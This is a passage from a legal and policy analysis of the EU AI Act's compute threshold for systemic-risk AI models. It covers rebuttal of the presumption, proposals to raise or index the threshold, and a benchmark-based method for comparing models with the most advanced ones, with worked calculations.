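The cases give only limited support to the idea that courts defer to the Commission on technical questions. The General Court upheld the decisions on TikTok and Edge, but it examined the reasoning closely and found two errors in the TikTok decision. In June 2026 it annulled Meta's designation for Marketplace, Facebook's classified advertising service. The General Court's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), a press release of 3 June, explains that the Commission had relied on data from the previous three years and ignored a limit on listings that Meta introduced in July 2023, weeks before the decision. The Commission had also failed to analyse concretely the effect of this change.

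The Marketplace case was about whether the service belonged in a DMA category, not about a rebuttal. But the court relied on the general principle that the legality of an EU decision depends on the facts when the EU institution adopts it. That principle may conflict with the Commission's plan to compare an AI model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. If much better models come out between the notification and the decision, the provider could argue that the Commission has to take them into account.

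### Where does the comparison break down?

User numbers are easier to observe than model capabilities, though they can still be disputed. ByteDance and the Commission counted TikTok's business users differently, and Edge's share was 3.9%, 5.6% or 5.8% depending on the data source. All three figures for Edge led to the same conclusion, however, and an outside firm can estimate a browser's user numbers without the developer's help. A benchmark score, by contrast, depends on the test conditions, which the provider usually controls.

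User numbers also have a natural scale. A browser with a tenth of Chrome's usage is ten times smaller, but a model that scores 40% on a benchmark is not necessarily half as capable as one that scores 80%. The questions it got wrong might be much harder than the ones it got right, or only slightly harder. An AI provider therefore cannot use the gaps in the Microsoft cases to work out how many percentage points behind its model needs to be to rebut the presumption.

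Under the DMA, arguments that manifestly call the presumption into question may lead only to a market investigation, in which the Commission decides whether the presumption is actually wrong. The Guidelines use the same test, but the AI Act has no such investigation. If passing the test is enough for an exception, the presumption is easier to rebut under the AI Act than under the DMA. If it is not enough, the Commission has to resolve the remaining doubts some other way, for example by requesting more information or testing the model itself. It could also reject any case that is not clear from the start, but then rebuttals like Microsoft's for Edge, which succeeded only after a five-month investigation, might fail.

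Delay also burdens an AI provider more, because it has to comply while it waits for a decision. Microsoft, by contrast, had no gatekeeper duties for Edge while the Commission investigated, and even a designated gatekeeper has six months to comply.

Finally, a platform can lose its designation if its user numbers fall. The Commission removed Marketplace from its list in April 2025, more than a year before the court's judgment, because the service no longer had enough business users. Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who described the judgment's impact as limited for this reason. A model's training compute never falls, so its provider cannot escape the presumption this way.

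## How well does training compute track capability, and should the threshold move?

A model's training compute never falls, so a model above the threshold stays above it unless the European Commission raises the threshold, which it has the power to do. The Commission has good reason to raise it if many models above 10^25 FLOP are no longer among the most advanced. Whether this is the case depends on how closely capability follows compute, and on how far the leading developers' training compute now exceeds the level that EU lawmakers chose in 2023.

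### The case for compute

Supporters of compute thresholds concede that compute is a crude measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends it only as an "initial filter" that selects models for closer scrutiny. The paper considers it the best filter available, mainly because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Compute is also known early, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without learning a developer's secrets. Because compute costs money, a threshold also spares developers with small budgets.

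Compute is also hard to game, since a developer that cuts it will usually end up with a weaker model. Heim and Koessler accept that some other measures would track risk more closely, such as "effective compute", which adjusts compute for the efficiency of the training methods, and direct tests of capabilities. But effective compute and capabilities are both harder to measure, and a capability test requires a finished model.

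The best evidence that compute matters comes from scaling laws, the observed patterns in how a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, falls as training compute grows. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), presents data on 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly go with lower loss. Heim is an author of both this study and the other work with the same title, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

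A model that predicts text well is not necessarily useful or dangerous. Erben and colleagues report that training compute correlates only weakly with average performance across many tasks, though well enough to allow some prediction. Compute is not a reliable guide to performance on any single task, where models with equal compute can differ widely, so a provider that submits one low benchmark score has shown little. A low average across many tasks is stronger evidence, because the Commission would expect a model trained with that much compute to have a high average.

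A crude threshold is easier to justify if regulators can exempt models it catches by mistake. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary duties based on compute, provided that regulators can later lift any that prove unnecessary. On this view, the rebuttal procedure in Article 52(2) helps justify a compute threshold.

### Capable models below the threshold

Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models, is among the critics. Its policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), argues that capability increasingly depends on things other than training compute, such as better data. For example, removing duplicates and poor text from the training data can improve a model without extra compute. The primer draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab at the time.

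Better algorithms have a similar effect. In a 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, 28 months before December 2026. If the trend has continued since then, a developer could now match a 10^25 FLOP model of August 2024 with about 9×10^23 FLOP. The plausible range of halving times gives 2×10^23 to 2.5×10^24 FLOP, all well below the threshold.

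This extrapolation is rough because the study measured loss rather than practical skills, and its data end before the current generation of models. Erben and colleagues add that experiments on algorithmic efficiency are too expensive to run at the scale of the largest models, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training run, often with little additional compute. Heim and Koessler write that such improvements can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the compute of the main run. That share has since grown in some cases. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of its R1 model's compute for later training to improve reasoning.

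Some of these gains are narrow. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on synthetic data, using only about 2% of the original training compute. Its score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, rose from 45% to 68%. But small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects than large ones, so a model could match the leading models on one benchmark without having high-impact capabilities.

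Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". It can pass on much of the teacher's ability, but the teacher's training compute does not count toward the student's total. The threshold also does not cover compute that a model uses after release. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, or generate several answers and select the best. A model with modest training compute may perform much better when it has more time to answer.

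Evidence that some models below the threshold are highly capable does not help a provider whose model is above it. Such evidence is a reason to classify those models too, and does not show that the provider's own model is weak. It may even hurt the provider's case, because it suggests that efficient methods can partly make up for lower compute. Suppose the leading models each took 5×10^26 FLOP to train, about 28 times as much as our company's model at 1.8×10^25. If the company's methods are five times as efficient as the leaders', the gap in effective compute is less than sixfold. The company would therefore have to convince the Commission that its methods are not unusually efficient.

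The Commission can individually designate capable models that fall below the threshold. Erben and colleagues therefore argue, in their reply to Hooker, that the EU need not lower the threshold to catch a dangerous small model, but the Commission would have to find such models itself. Cohere also warns that developers may deliberately stay just below a threshold and improve their models in ways that do not count toward it.

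### Weaker models above the threshold

The presumption catches too many models mainly because the most advanced models have improved since the threshold was set. According to Erben and colleagues, the drafters probably chose 10^25 FLOP to capture models comparable to the most advanced ones at the time. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, the largest training runs would grow by a factor of 64 to 125 in three years, while the threshold stayed the same. A provider can use this directly, because the Act's standard for comparison is today's most advanced models, not those of 2023.

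Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the models above either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP as of December 2026, because developers rarely publish their training compute. The research organisation Epoch AI had identified more than 30 above 10^25 by June 2025. Erben and colleagues' forecasts for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide a range for planning. Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. The "tens of models" that Bertuzzi mentioned in April 2026 would be consistent with any of these except the highest.

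The threshold also exempts fewer small developers than it once did. Erben and colleagues, using a 2024 source, put the cost of training with 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million, and report that the price of computation falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year. At that rate, the same amount of computation would cost less than $4 million two years later, which is still a lot for a university but not for a well-funded start-up.

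Some developers get less capability out of their compute. Cohere notes that several small models outperform the much larger Falcon 180B, although this compares parameter counts rather than training compute. It also notes that multilingual models need more compute for each additional language. A model trained in all 24 official EU languages might therefore cross the threshold while reasoning less well than an English-language model trained with the same compute. Its provider could plausibly argue that the model is less capable than others with similar compute, but would need to show that it lags across subjects. Otherwise, the Commission could reply that competence in 24 languages is itself a sign of generality.

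The rules for counting compute can also inflate the figure. If a developer merges two separately trained models, adding up their compute overstates the merged model's capability, because capabilities do not add up in the same way. Combining ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into a "mixture of experts", in which different parts of the model handle different inputs, could count as 10^26 FLOP or as 10^25. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, but acknowledge that developers could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

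There is also disagreement over whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Recital 111 of the Act expressly includes it, but Erben and colleagues would leave it out because a developer can reuse the data for other models. A provider that generated a large amount of private data and discarded most of it could fairly argue that its compute total overstates its model's capabilities.

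A provider whose model is close to the threshold may find it easier to dispute the compute estimate than the model's capability, since there is no presumption to rebut if the total is below 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, one based on hardware use and the other on the number of parameters, and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A difference of that size could put a model estimated at 1.2×10^25 FLOP below the threshold, but not our company's model, because 1.8×10^25 divided by 1.4 is still about 1.3×10^25.

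Cohere also objects that even an accurate measure of capability would not measure risk, because a model's risks also depend on its training data and how people use it. This is a reasonable criticism of the law, but it does not help a capability argument, because it does not show that the model is less capable than the leading models.

### Exceptions or a new threshold?

If many models above the threshold lag for the same reason, proving this separately for each makes little sense, because every provider would have to prepare its own evidence and the Commission would have to decide each case. A higher threshold would release all of these models from the presumption at once. Developers would also know before training whether the presumption would apply, whereas they can rarely know that early whether a rebuttal would succeed. The advantage of a rebuttal is that it concerns the actual model,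 so it can distinguish a weak model from a strong one trained with the same compute.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They believe that 10^25 captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the threshold should cover only the 10 to 20 or so most advanced models. A regulator with limited staff could then examine each one properly. Their recommendation does not represent the Commission's position.

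The argument from staffing is practical and should not carry much weight in deciding which models meet the legal definition, because the AI Office's workload does not affect a model's capabilities. If the office cannot examine 100 models closely, it could examine 15 closely and the rest more lightly.

A better argument for a higher threshold is that the Act's definition is relative. Heim and Koessler write that more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, because less compute now produces the same capability. They also give two reasons to raise it: evidence that the captured models pose little risk, and the growing number of small companies that cross it. But the reason for lowering it applies only if the law is meant to capture a fixed level of capability. Article 3(64) instead compares models with the most advanced ones, whose developers also benefit from better algorithms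 and use more compute. As long as the largest training runs keep growing, the relative definition favours a higher threshold.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP still faces two objections. First, a provider whose model took 8×10^25 FLOP but matches the leading models through excellent methods would no longer have to notify the Commission on the basis of its compute. The Commission would have to find the model and make the case that it poses systemic risk, without the help of a presumption. Second, the new threshold would soon be out of date. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets only 17 to 20 months of growth. By that estimate, 10^26 was a better threshold when the JRC published the study in October 2025 than it is now.

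### A threshold that moves by itself

Erben and colleagues also consider a threshold tied to the largest known training run, for example at one-tenth of its compute. If the largest run took 5×10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5×10^25, and our company's model would fall well below it. A moving threshold fits the relative definition better than any fixed number, and it would also keep the workload steady. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 models a year would use at least one-tenth of the largest run's compute from 2025 to 2028, while the yearly number above a fixed threshold would keep growing.

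A moving threshold would create uncertainty for developers. A company could plan a training run to stay below the threshold but end up above it because another developer's expected record-breaking run never happened. Erben and colleagues point out that leading developers could also influence the threshold through what they disclose and when. The rule would still miss highly capable models trained with little compute.

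A single very large training run could also distort the rule. If one developer trained a model with 5×10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5×10^26, and most of its competitors' best models might immediately fall below it. Erben and colleagues suggest making the rule more robust by using the overall trend among leading models. Article 51(3) allows the Commission to "amend the thresholds", but it is unclear whether that includes replacing a number with a formula. The Commission could avoid that question by periodically calculating and adopting a new number, although the European Parliament and the Council would have several months to object to each one.

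Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, and elsewhere in the study they suggest reviews twice a year. Either approach could take account of evidence that a formula leaves out. Both would require staff with the right expertise, and frequent changes would make it harder for developers to plan.

### Writing benchmarks into the rule

Instead of relying on compute, the Commission could use a delegated act to specify benchmarks for high-impact capabilities. Cohere proposes a similar "dynamic" threshold that would cover models scoring in the upper percentiles on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. A provider could then look up the test and see how far its model was from the threshold. The test could also identify capable models that took little compute to train. Lowering the compute threshold enough to include those models would also bring in many others.

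However, a model's percentile rank can rise just because weaker models are released. A model ranked 12th out of 40 is in the top 30%. If other developers then release 60 weaker models, it moves into the top 12%, although neither it nor the leading models have changed. A threshold set at a fixed distance from the best models would avoid this problem and be closer to the Act's definition.

Any benchmark in a delegated act could also become obsolete while the Parliament and the Council were still examining the act. The Commission might do better to specify how it will choose and update benchmarks than to name particular ones. Erben and colleagues raise more basic concerns, including that scores depend on how prompts are worded and that developers can deliberately make a model underperform. They also note that nobody can test a model before it is trained, so benchmarks could supplement the compute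 threshold but not replace it as an early warning.

### Industry's capability-based option

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry position paper, proposes a capability-based test as an optional alternative to compute. Microsoft Deutschland GmbH filed the paper in the German parliament's public lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025). Microsoft sent it to Germany's economy ministry on 23 June 2025, less than a month before the Commission published its Guidelines.

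In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft describes capability evaluations as the best measure in principle but accepts compute for now. It says benchmarks do not yet offer enough legal certainty because models soon approach the maximum score, new tests keep replacing old ones, and there are no standard methods. It also calls for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and wants the Commission to stop counting compute used for synthetic data.

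Microsoft works out the capability test in detail only for modified versions of existing models. A draft of the Code of Practice would have relieved a provider of some safety duties for a modified model if, among other conditions, it scored no higher than the original on all leading benchmarks of general capability. Microsoft considers it sufficient if the modified model does no better in a majority of relevant categories. It suggests six:

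- general reasoning
- science and mathematics
- spatial understanding
- reasoning over long texts
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

The majority rule looks too generous. A modified model could match the original in the first four categories, greatly surpass it in the last two, and still pass. Yet autonomy and software engineering are probably the abilities that matter most for large-scale cyberattacks.

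If the capability test were optional, providers of weak models with high compute would choose it, while providers of strong models with low compute would choose the compute test. The rule would then correct only the errors that burden providers. A mandatory capability test would also correct the errors that leave strong models below the compute threshold.

A provider above the threshold can already argue from capability under Article 52(2). A right to rebut the presumption by reaching a set benchmark score would mainly free it from relying on the Commission's judgement. That would be valuable, particularly for a small company that cannot afford a long dispute. But the Commission could hardly create this right in its Guidelines, which cannot override the presumption in Article 51(2). Creating it would require at least a delegated act, and perhaps an amendment to the Act.

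### Thresholds outside the EU

California, New York and South Korea all use a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and none has a procedure like Article 52(2). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes compute part of the definition of a "frontier model" and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California closely after amendments in 2026. In both states, a developer above the compute threshold cannot avoid its duties by proving that its model is weak, although a developer with low revenue escapes most of them whatever its model can do. South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026. Its implementing decree appears to require that a system meet the compute threshold, use the most advanced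 technology and have the potential to seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A Korean developer could presumably argue that its system fails one of the last two conditions, which comes close to a rebuttal, but the law does not start from a presumption against the developer. Our company's model would fall below all three thresholds.

### Has the Commission acted?

The Commission has considered raising the threshold since at least mid-2025. In July 2025, the news service MLex reported that at a meeting on 18 September, the Commission would inform member states of its plan to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism, presumably one more developed than the mechanism in Article 52(2).

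In February 2026, the review of the compute threshold was one of the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission had "de-prioritised" work on the criteria for systemic risk, but it was unclear whether this ruled out action in 2026.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Commission has proposed or adopted a delegated act under Article 51(3) or revised the July 2025 Guidelines.

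The timing could determine whether the presumption applies to a provider's model. Suppose the Commission adopts a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on 15 January 2027. If neither the Parliament nor the Council objects or asks for more time, the change could take effect in mid-April. Our company would still have to notify the Commission in March under the old rule, but the presumption would no longer apply when its model passed 10^25 FLOP around 24 April. If either institution asked for three more months, the old threshold would remain until at least mid-July, and the company would have to comply with Article 55 from late April unless the Commission had already accepted its rebuttal.

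## Can a basket of benchmarks show that a model is behind the frontier?

One low benchmark score is weak evidence that a model is behind the frontier, so a provider making a capability argument needs to combine results from several tests. The most detailed proposal so far comes from three external experts, in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025). It combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into a single number and compares that with a reference model's number, which marks the line between the most advanced models and the rest.

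A basket of benchmarks can show that a model is far behind the frontier. For a model close to the cutoff, the result depends mainly on which reference model the regulator picks. The four benchmarks in the worked example are also out of date, because the best models of 2026 score too well on them.

The experts wrote the study for the JRC, the Commission's research centre. The Commission released it with five others in October 2025 and expects them to inform its work on the AI Act, but the JRC's editors warn readers not to take the study's recommendations as the Commission's position. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51. A provider can use the method to organise its evidence, but a low score would not entitle the provider to an exception.

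### Choosing the benchmarks

Under the proposal, the regulator would choose the benchmarks, perhaps with advice from experts in several disciplines. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that each benchmark should meet five criteria:

- Researchers and developers already accept it. Signs of this include more than 100 citations and regular use in developers' own comparisons of leading models.
- It measures general abilities, or adds a skill that the other benchmarks miss.
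- It is not saturated. A benchmark counts as saturated if the three most capable models all score within one percentage point of the maximum.
- All its questions are public, if providers are to test their own models.
- It is cheap to run. As a rough guide, a test should cost no more than $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days.

If a good benchmark is too expensive to run in full, the regulator can specify a subset of it. For example, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest using 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model must fix bugs in real software.

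Some of the criteria conflict. Public questions let a provider check its own model, but they can end up in training data, so the study suggests the regulator might also keep some hidden tests.

The proposed basket contains six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with ten options each, drawn from many academic subjects. GPQA-diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and MATH-level-5 contains the hardest problems from a large mathematics benchmark. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short programs. The other two, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, test agents, which are models that use tools to work through longer tasks. The worked example uses only the first four.

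The tester must run every model under the same conditions. For the first four benchmarks, the model gets no sample answers in the prompt and reasons step by step before it answers. The tester runs MMLU-Pro once and averages three runs of each of the others. These conditions will not always bring out a model's best performance, but they only need to be equally fair to all models, because the method measures the distance between them.

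### From four scores to one

The regulator starts with a table of many models' scores on every benchmark. It standardises each score by subtracting the benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. If the average is 40% and the standard deviation is 15 points, a model that scores 55% gets a standardised score of 1. Without this step, the benchmark with the widest range of scores would count the most.

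The next step is principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique for summarising many measurements with a few numbers. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so if we plot each model as a point on a graph with one axis per benchmark, the points form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along it is a weighted sum of its standardised scores, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this sum as general capability.

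The idea comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which applied PCA to the benchmark scores of 77 language models. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together explained about 97%.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested 33 models on four benchmarks and got a weaker result, with the first component accounting for 69% of the variation in scores. The remaining 31% consists of differences that are lost when each model is given a single number, for instance when a model is much better at programming than at science.

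Let M be a model's score on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. Their formula is then:

Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

A score of zero is the average of the 33 models. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight because the models' scores on it vary least, so each percentage point counts for more. After standardisation, the four benchmarks contribute almost equally, with shares between 23% and 26%.

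A plain average of the four percentages would therefore rank the models in much the same order. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest roughly equal weights as a simpler alternative, and would also let the regulator set the weights. A provider may prefer the plain average because it is easier to explain. The result depends mostly on which benchmarks go into the basket and which model serves as the reference, and much less on the statistical method.

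### Working out the score

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, scored 73.2% on MMLU-Pro, 35.9% on GPQA-diamond, 45.2% on MATH-level-5 and 82.9% on HumanEval. The formula gives 1.90 + 1.17 + 1.04 + 1.64 − 5.25, or about 0.51. The study's own figure is 0.52. The published weights are rounded, which makes all four results below slightly too low:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score with rounded weights | Score in the study |
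|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.81 | 1.83 |

Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model in their example, so the line is at 0.99. Llama and Mistral Large fall below it, and DeepSeek-V3 is well above. With the rounded weights, GPT-4o itself gets 0.98 and falls below the line. This rounding error is small but could matter in a close case, so a provider should use the same weights for its own model and the reference.

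The two models' scores should also come from the same tester. Llama trails GPT-4o by 0.47, and more than half of this gap comes from GPQA-diamond. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports a much higher GPQA score for Llama, 51.1%, though possibly on a different selection of questions. Using this figure in the formula would raise Llama to about 1.0, just above the line. But Meta also found a higher score for GPT-4o, 53.6%, which would raise the line to about 1.3. Llama is behind GPT-4o in both sets of tests and would look equal only if the two sets were mixed.

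### Where benchmarks and training compute disagree

Setting the benchmark scores beside training compute shows where the two tests would classify a model differently:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Benchmark score | At or above GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | yes | 0.52 | no |
| Mistral Large 2411 | about 2.1×10^25 | yes | 0.94 | no |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9×10^24 | no | 1.11 | yes |
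| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3×10^24 | no | 1.83 | yes |
| o3-mini | probably below 10^25 | no | 3.11 | yes |

The tests give conflicting results for all five. These examples are not representative, since compute and benchmark scores tend to rise together.

The comparison between Llama and DeepSeek-V3 is the most reliable, because the developers published the necessary figures. Meta gives Llama's training compute directly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6 × P × D rule, with P as the number of parameters in use, gives 6 × (3.7×10^10) × (1.48×10^13) = 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Meta used more than 11 times as much compute, but Llama scored lower on all four benchmarks.

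The work of Ruan and colleagues helps explain this. They found that capability rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute within a family of models, such as the different sizes of Llama 2. The relationship is approximately

capability = θ × log(compute) + ν

where θ and ν are numbers that differ from one family to another. Compute is therefore a good guide for comparing two models from the same family, and a worse one for comparing models from different developers. The presumption makes the second kind of comparison. A provider with an inefficient training method may have a good case for an exception, and benchmarks can help it make that case.

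The other compute figures are less certain. They come from Epoch AI, which rates its estimate for Mistral Large 2, an earlier version of Mistral Large 2411, as low-precision. Epoch AI thinks o3-mini was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP because the model is small. As a reasoning model, o3-mini also uses a lot of compute while answering, which the threshold doesn't count.

Some compute estimates cannot serve as an independent check on benchmarks. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, as it did to get 3.8×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute is known. For Qwen2.5-72B, it gave 1.5×10^25 FLOP, although the true figure is 7.9×10^24. The Commission should not use such an estimate to confirm that a high-scoring model is above the threshold, and a provider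 should not use one to show that a low-scoring model is below it.

The disagreements differ in their legal effect. Meta would have to rebut the presumption for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, and could offer the benchmark results as evidence. DeepSeek would have nothing to rebut, because its model is below the threshold.

### The reference model decides the outcome

Hobbhahn and colleagues describe their choice of GPT-4o as arbitrary. Their data are from February 2025, and eight of the other 32 models already scored higher. By July 2025, they thought that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. Neither is among the 33 models, but an early version of o1 is. The result changes a great deal with the reference:

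| Reference model | Line | Models at or above it (of 33) | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.49 | 14 | above | above |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 9 | below | above |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.10 | 4 | below | below |
| o1-preview | 2.79 | 2 | below | below |

The strength of the evidence also depends on which model Llama is compared with. It is only 0.3 percentage points behind GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro and 2.4 on MATH-level-5. It would be hard to say that such small gaps "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Llama trails o1-preview by 8 points on MMLU-Pro, 36 on GPQA-diamond, 28 on MATH-level-5 and 12 on HumanEval, which makes a much better case for rebuttal. The Commission could still cite Meta's own claim in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that its model "performs on par with leading language models such as GPT-4".

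PCA ranks the models but cannot identify the right reference model, because somebody still has to decide how far down the ranking the most advanced group extends. Hobbhahn and colleagues want the line to separate the weakest model in that group from the strongest model outside it. That assumes the regulator already knows which models belong to the group.

They would leave the decision to the enforcement authority, which would base it on legal, policy and risk considerations. The legal definition may not give the authority that much freedom, because the test in Article 3(64) is whether a model matches "the most advanced" models, which is a question of fact, even if a vague one. If the Commission chose an old and fairly weak reference model as a precaution, a provider could object that its model was being compared with the wrong group.

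Placing the line at a natural gap in the ranking would make the choice less arbitrary. GPT-4o is a poor place for it by this standard, because Mistral Large is only 0.05 lower. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.78, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 1.34, is almost nine times as wide. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the reference, six models would be at or above the line, and small errors would be less likely to move any model across it. A gap like this may not always exist, and a new release could fill it within weeks.

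The regulator would also have to name the exact version of the reference model. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard from a company that tests language models, gives 50.3% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and 53.8% for the November 2024 version. In the formula, this difference amounts to about 0.12, more than twice the distance between Mistral Large and GPT-4o. The regulator would have to specify the model's settings too. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 69.4% on the same leaderboard when it answers normally and 75.0% in its extended "thinking" mode. If the reference were described only as "Claude Sonnet 4", a provider would not know which score it had to stay below.

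### Early exits for weak models

Running the whole basket would be a waste of money for a model that is obviously weak. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore propose three steps, with percentages that they describe as illustrative:

1. The provider runs MMLU-Pro. If the model scores below 65%, it does not count as having high-impact capabilities, and testing ends.
2. The provider runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. The model is also out if it scores lower than "40% and 45% respectively".
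3. The provider runs the remaining benchmarks and calculates the overall score.

The second step is ambiguous about whether a model must miss both marks to leave the process or only one. Llama 3.1 405B misses the mark on GPQA-diamond, with 35.9%, but its 45.2% on MATH-level-5 is 0.2 percentage points above the mark. Its provider can stop after step 2 if one low score is enough, but otherwise has to continue with the expensive agent benchmarks.

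Of the 33 models, 14 pass the first step. Of those, 11 pass the second step if one low score is enough to exclude a model, and 13 pass if it takes two. The two models affected, Llama and Claude 3 Opus, both fall below GPT-4o's line anyway, so in this example the ambiguity affects only the cost of testing.

It could change the outcome for a more uneven model. A model that scored 80% on MMLU-Pro, 39% on GPQA-diamond and 95% on both MATH-level-5 and HumanEval would have an overall score of 2.17, far above GPT-4o's, but it would exit at step 2 if one low score were enough. The study's summary supports the reading that one is enough, since it describes the exits as being for models that "perform poorly on individual benchmarks". Requiring a model to fall below both thresholds seems better for a legal test, because otherwise a provider that wanted a low result would only have to hold its model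 back on one benchmark.

The first step has the same weakness, because it relies on MMLU-Pro alone. It makes more sense as a way to save money on clear cases than as proof that a model is weak. For a model above 10^25 FLOP, the Commission would probably want the full set of results anyway, since the provider has to rebut a presumption.

### How stable is the ranking?

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested whether the ranking of the 33 models survives changes in the data. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of models and checks whether the two stay in the same order. It is 1 if every pair does and 0 if half of the pairs switch. With 33 models there are 528 pairs, so each result can be converted into a number of switches:

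| Change to the data | Kendall's tau | Pairs that switch |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 points on every score | 0.97 | 9 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 | 23 |
| Random noise of 10 points | 0.82 | 48 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 | 18 to 23 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 | 31 to 53 |

(The noise figures are standard deviations. For 10 points, the study prints both 0.72 and 0.82, but 0.72 does not correspond to a whole number of switches among 528 pairs, so 0.82 is probably right.)

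They also calculated the component from fewer models. Leaving out 20 of the 33 hardly changed the ranking (average tau of 0.98), and leaving out 30 still gave 0.81. So the regulator would not need an enormous table of models to get usable weights.

The authors call their analysis preliminary but conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. This seems fair for the ranking as a whole. But a provider needs to know whether its own model would end up on the other side of the cutoff, and an average over all pairs does not show that, because most pairs in the table are far apart and would never switch order.

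The formula gives rough estimates for individual models. If every score carried independent noise of 2.5 points, Mistral Large would overtake GPT-4o in about 39% of cases, and Llama 3.1 405B would do so in about 0.5%. With noise of 5 points, the figure for Llama rises to about 10%. So the method separates Llama from GPT-4o fairly well, but treats Mistral Large and GPT-4o as different when they are practically tied.

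Real errors can also be larger than the simulated ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider their noise levels big, but Meta's GPQA score for Llama is 15 points higher than theirs. Their table also contains some strange results, which they partly acknowledge by saying that the example has "many known failures". The DeepSeek-R1 run failed because the model kept running out of tokens before it could answer. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly ahead of o1-preview. This may be one of the missing entries that Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in with a statistical estimate. Random noise with an average of zero does not imitate such failures, which push one model's score far in one direction.

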